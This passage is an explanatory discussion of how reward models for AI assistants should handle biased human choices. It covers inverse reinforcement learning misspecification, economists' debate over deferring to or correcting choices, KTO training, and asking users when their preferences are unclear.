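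The bound guarantees little when c is small, as it is for G+ and G−. In the earlier expected-utility fit, the unknown quantity was the sum of two utility differences, between £14 and £12 and between £96 and £90. If utility equals pounds, the true sum is 8, and the standard model with β = 1 predicts that 40% of people will choose G−. But 68% did, and the fitted sum was −15. Each difference has a weight of only 0.05, so c is about 0.0005 and the bound permits an error of up to 24, close to the actual error of 23.

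*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors leave the program's conclusions intact. If people choose each option at least some of the time, the Boltzmann model identifies the best one as long as people choose it more often than any other. Biases that mislead only a minority therefore don't prevent the model from identifying the best option, but the combined form of G+ and G− does not meet this condition. Ranking every possible plan correctly, including plans that mix options at random, is much harder, and the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to do so only if its sole error is the value of β.

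In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that even very mild errors in the model of the person can cause very large errors in the reward. They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward. Suppose the true rewards for G+ and G− are 0.01 and 0, and the program learns 0 and 0.01. The learned rewards are very close to the true ones, but the assistant recommends the wrong gamble. If the program learns 100 and 0, the rewards are far off but the recommendation is correct. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all plans in the same order.

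Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist, and that relying on their bound when its conditions fail could lead to very bad inferences that nobody notices. To guard against this, a developer can hold back some planted pairs when fitting the bias model, then check that the learned reward ranks them correctly. This check is informative if the reward can be any function of the text. But an expected utility that rises with money will rank the pairs correctly even if the bias model is wrong, so a developer using one should instead check how well the reward and bias model together predict raters' choices on pairs not used for fitting.

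## Deferring to the choice as it was made

A developer who misjudges a bias can make the reward worse by correcting for it. Deferring avoids this risk because the developer counts the choice as it stands. The case for deferring doesn't require raters to reason well. Its best-known defenders in economics accept that irrelevant details affect what people choose, but they doubt that a consistent set of preferences underlies those choices.

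### Doubts about true preferences

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise attempts to work out what a person would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. They say these attempts treat a human being as a perfectly rational agent stuck inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists.

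One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who had just received a mug and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as much, so the two figures look inconsistent. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

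They also imagine a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. Suppose Joe had perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He would then know exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is, but there may be no correct way to weigh enjoyment against health. If his reasons don't settle which to take, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is in front. Even a perfect reasoner's choices could then depend on the display, and there would be no hidden preference for an economist to recover.

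Infante and colleagues also object to a method much like discarding the weights in TAX. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker had proposed fitting cumulative prospect theory to a client's choices and then removing its distortion of probabilities as an error. Infante and colleagues ask where the error is, since the experimenter has just told people the probabilities. The same question applies to TAX, which gives the two small prizes in G+ 60% of the weight. The weights predict what people choose without describing a false belief, because nobody who has read that the prizes' combined chance is 10% believes it is 60%.

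However, Infante and colleagues make an exception that seems to cover G+ and G−. Energy suppliers often sell the same product under different tariffs, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to call this a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever the customer perceives. Dominance ranks G+ above G− in much the same way. But dominance doesn't rank $25 in cash against the gift-card lottery or determine how cautious a person should be, so their objection is much stronger on those questions.

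The philosopher Daniel Hausman, another target of the critique, replied in the same journal, questioning the claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and little evidence behind them (Hausman, 2016). Another reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Someone who wants as much money as possible and prefers G− to G+ has attitudes that don't fit together, and we can point this out without imagining an inner agent.

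Often, though, a person can become consistent in more than one way. Leonard Savage, whose axioms are a standard foundation for expected utility theory, initially made the usual choices in the Allais paradox. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets and decided that he wouldn't give up a sure $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million, so he changed his answer to the second Allais question. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this was the only correct solution, since changing the first answer would also have made him consistent. But a rater who wants more money has only one consistent choice between G+ and G−.

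### Leaving the decision with the person

Sugden, who co-wrote the critique, argues that economists can respect people's choices without first testing whether those choices are rational. In *Disengaging liberalism from rationality* and related work, he replaces welfare with principles of opportunity and mutual advantage. On this view, an arrangement is good for people if it lets them get what they turn out to want, even if they want something different tomorrow. Infante and colleagues add that citizens who know their choices depend on context might still want public officials to respect those choices.

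Thoma (2020), discussing Sugden's work, points to humility about other people's interests as a further liberal reason for deference. A developer who sees a dominance violation may have left something out of the description of the outcomes, such as the chooser's regret or suspicion of an unexplained offer. The economist Michael Bacharach made a more general version of this point, which Infante and colleagues use to defend Joe. If Joe sees his options as "the cake at the front" and "the fruit at the back", moving the food gives him different options, and he can rank them differently without contradicting himself.

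Unrestricted, this defence would excuse any choice, because a developer can always add a detail to the outcome that makes the choice sensible. The added detail should therefore predict something beyond the choice it was added to explain. A person who avoids regret should stop choosing the dominated lottery when the two draws are separate. A person who distrusts odd transactions should also pay less in odd transactions that carry no risk, as Mislavsky and Simonsohn's participants did. To defend G− this way, we would have to suppose that raters care how many lines a prize takes up on the page, although they will receive only the money.

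Bernheim and colleagues, who do exclude some choices from the evidence, also urge restraint. They draw on an argument Bernheim made in 2025, that the principles of classical liberalism call for a high standard of proof before anyone overrules a freely made choice. To see what this implies, suppose that overruling a valid choice is k times as bad as leaving a mistake uncorrected. A planner should then overrule the choice only if

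probability that it is a mistake > k / (k + 1)

With k = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with k = 9 it is 90%. The evidence against G− could plausibly meet even the 90% threshold, since most people choose G+ once the branches line up. The evidence against turning down an uncertain gift card is weaker, because researchers still disagree about the cause. The right k also depends on what the assistant does, since a recommendation that the user can easily reject overrules less than an automatic purchase.

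### What is left to defer to

Most people's choice between G+ and G− changes with the display, so an assistant instructed to respect that choice still can't tell which gamble to recommend. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made this argument using the example of a cafeteria director, as Infante and colleagues recount. The director can't give customers what they would choose on their own, because their choice depends on where she puts the food. An assistant that describes two gambles to a user is in the same position, because it has to choose some wording.

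An assistant that follows the user's choice under each display can also lose the user money. Birnbaum and Navarrete's students said they would pay several dollars to have the dominated gamble instead of the other. Suppose an assistant holds G+ for a user like this. A seller describes the gambles in combined form, and the assistant pays $5 to swap G+ for G−. The seller then shows the split form, and the assistant pays $1 to swap back. The user has the original gamble and $6 less. Infante and colleagues observe that inconsistent people need not lose money this way, because they can refuse every exchange. But an assistant trained to act on the students' choices would accept both exchanges.

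Raters also usually choose for other people. Respect for autonomy is a reason to let someone take G− for themselves, but not to give it to others because that person chose it. An assistant that follows the 68% majority recommends G− to every user, including the third or so who would have chosen G+ even in combined form.

Infante and colleagues suggest an approach they call regularisation for people who must decide on someone else's behalf, such as a doctor with incomplete information about what a patient wants. The doctor can adjust the patient's stated preferences until they fit a workable model, as long as nobody claims that the patient already had the adjusted preferences. This would let a developer require that more money is better, and present that as a rule for acting on users' behalf rather than a finding about raters' preferences.

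### Predicting behaviour and inferring what people want

Computer scientists and economists have made a parallel case against deference using ordinary software. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) argues that algorithms trained on people's behaviour fail to reflect their preferences when psychological biases affect that behaviour. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) develops the argument with an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to cope by buying only small bags. The pantry learns that Doritos disappear quickly and orders large bags, which makes the owner worse off even though the pantry predicted their behaviour perfectly.

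They call this an inversion problem, meaning that the developer wants to know a mental state but must infer it from data on behaviour. More data of the same kind improves predictions of behaviour but doesn't solve the problem. A robot umpire trained on human umpires' calls would learn their strike zone, an irregular oval, instead of the rectangle in baseball's rule book. A reward model trained on choices of G− makes a similar error by learning what people chose instead of what dominance requires.

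Their evidence from real software comes from an audit of Facebook. In the United States, the algorithm that orders posts ranked those by friends of another race lower, even after the researchers accounted for the user's interest in the content. A second audit found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India. When asked directly, users said they valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends did not show the same bias, and Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the difference to users accepting friends more deliberately than they scroll through posts. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Some users may have given the answer that sounded better, so the survey is also an imperfect measure of what they wanted.

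A developer using this approach has to define what they are trying to infer. Kleinberg and colleagues define a preference as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, though they concede that nobody can hope to measure "true preferences". Infante and colleagues doubt that even this definition works, since slow, conscious thinking may have evolved to support quicker processes and may be unable to settle every choice alone. In practice, asking raters to think harder would not be enough, because people who had just finished a training exercise on the two forms still mostly chose G−, so the developer has to change what raters are thinking about.

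Still, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that an imperfect inference can be very useful. Search engines improved once their designers accounted for people's habit of clicking on results near the top, even though the designers knew little else about what searchers were thinking. When the data can't identify a mental state exactly, an algorithm can consider a range of possibilities. The pantry could keep ordering fruit as usual and treat only the Doritos as ambiguous.

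### Training on the choices as given

The simplest way to defer is to fit a free-form reward to the choices and accept the result. An assistant using the scores from Ahler and Sood's first survey would recommend $25 in cash over the gift-card lottery, but would reverse this advice if the description guaranteed at least $50. Both recommendations defer to the raters, so deferring this way makes the advice depend on one sentence in the description.

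A less obvious form of deference is to build people's way of valuing things into the training objective. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, did this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and may feel losses more strongly. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs no pairs, only a label saying whether each answer is desirable. It trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model, to maximise

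λ_D · σ(c · (r − z₀)) for a desirable answer

λ_U · σ(c · (z₀ − r)) for an undesirable one

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the current system to its probability before this training. The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the system's own answers. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts, and c sets how quickly the value levels off.

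Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the method matched or outperformed methods based on pairs. They suggest that successful training objectives "work in part because they reflect human biases in decision-making", though they think the best objective depends on the setting. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) extended the method to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) adapted it to make reasoning models more factual.

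The human bias in KTO concerns the labels, not the prizes in a lottery. It contains nothing like TAX's extra weight on small prizes, so it wouldn't choose G− of its own accord. But it does follow the majority of the labels, and more sharply than the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a share q of an answer's labels are desirable and the two weights are both 1. The average value is then

q · σ(z) + (1 − q) · (1 − σ(z)) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1) · σ(z), where z = c · (r − z₀)

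This is highest at the largest possible z if q is above one half and at the smallest possible z if q is below one half, so a moderate value of z is never best.

In Ahler and Sood's first survey, 38.5% of people chose the lottery over the cash, and 63.5% chose the $50 card over the cash. If the developer labels each chosen option desirable and each rejected one undesirable, training keeps lowering the lottery's learned reward and raising the card's for as long as it continues. With the guarantee added, 55.3% chose the lottery, so training raises its learned reward instead. These results also depend on how the labels are weighted. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people feel losses of money 2.25 times as strongly as gains. If undesirable labels count 2.25 times as much as desirable ones, 69% of people must choose an option for its learned reward to rise, and even the $50 card doesn't reach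 that threshold.

A developer could defer more literally by keeping TAX's distorted values as the reward. The assistant would then recommend G− in combined form. It would also recommend the gift-card lottery over both alternatives, because TAX never assigns a gamble a lower value than its worst prize.

### Leaving the pair unranked and asking

The remaining approach is to rank two options only when raters' choices agree across descriptions, and otherwise to ask the user. This is a relaxed version of Bernheim and Rangel's rule. In both of Ahler and Sood's main surveys, the $50 card scored above the cash, so the assistant can rank the card higher. Depending on the survey and the description, the lottery scored from 1.02 below the card to 0.17 above it, and from 0.47 below the cash to 1.32 above it. Some of this variation is sampling error, but the assistant has no consistent ranking of the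 lottery against the card or the cash.

| Approach | Cash, card or lottery | Cash or lottery | Cash or lottery, with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form reward | Card | Cash | Lottery |
| KTO, equal weights | Card | Cash | Lottery |
| TAX values as the reward | Lottery | Lottery | Lottery |
| Unranked | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |

Asking the user fits Sugden's argument better than training on raters' choices does, because the person who receives the prize makes the decision. It also lets people with unusual reasons act on them. Suppose one user in ten objects to gambling and would place no value on a prize won in a lottery. An assistant that takes the lottery for everyone costs each of these users the $25 in cash, an average of $2.50 across all users. Most people would answer a short question for less than that. With G+ and G−, asking is hardly worthwhile, because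 the gambles differ by 40 cents on average and few users are likely to have a reason to want the worse one.

The question needs careful wording, or it will reproduce the original problem. "Would you like $25 or a lottery ticket?" invites the answer that Ahler and Sood's participants gave. The assistant should instead explain that one option is a gift card worth at least $50, with a random draw deciding whether it is worth $100, and the other is $25 in cash. If the user still wants the cash, the assistant should accept that.

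Robotics researchers are working on when and how to ask users what they meant. Li and Porfirio (2026) want robots to turn an imperfect instruction into an expression of the user's intent that contains all the necessary information and nothing more. For the lottery, the only missing information may be whether the user minds a random draw.

Tiffany Horter, whose team proposed lowering β for biased choices, describes a project with a similar aim in *Why We Need Fallible Humans in AI Alignment*. Its robots follow a person's intention when it seems to differ from their words. When the robot suspects an error, a language model suggests what the person probably meant, and the robot can check before acting. If someone asks for a tomato when there are none in the house, the robot might offer a similar ingredient. If someone tells it to put the dishes in the dishwasher, it might point out that some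 of them aren't dishwasher-safe. Horter objects to discarding "bad" feedback because even a mistaken instruction gives some information about what the person wants.

A request for the $25 is like the instruction about the dishes in that the assistant can carry it out, but the user may not know what they would lose. These examples illustrate the project's purpose but don't show how often people would welcome the interruption. The nearest evidence is that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often revised choices that broke a rule they had endorsed, though less often for dominance than for the standard rules as a whole. So some users would probably welcome a correction. Nobody appears to have asked users whether they want an assistant to follow, correct or query a dominated choice.

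A developer could find out with a fairly small survey. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a company doesn't need to question every user, because it can learn from a sample how behaviour relates to what people want and apply the result to similar cases. The survey would have to cover different kinds of violation separately, since someone who welcomes a correction about G− may not want one about gambling.
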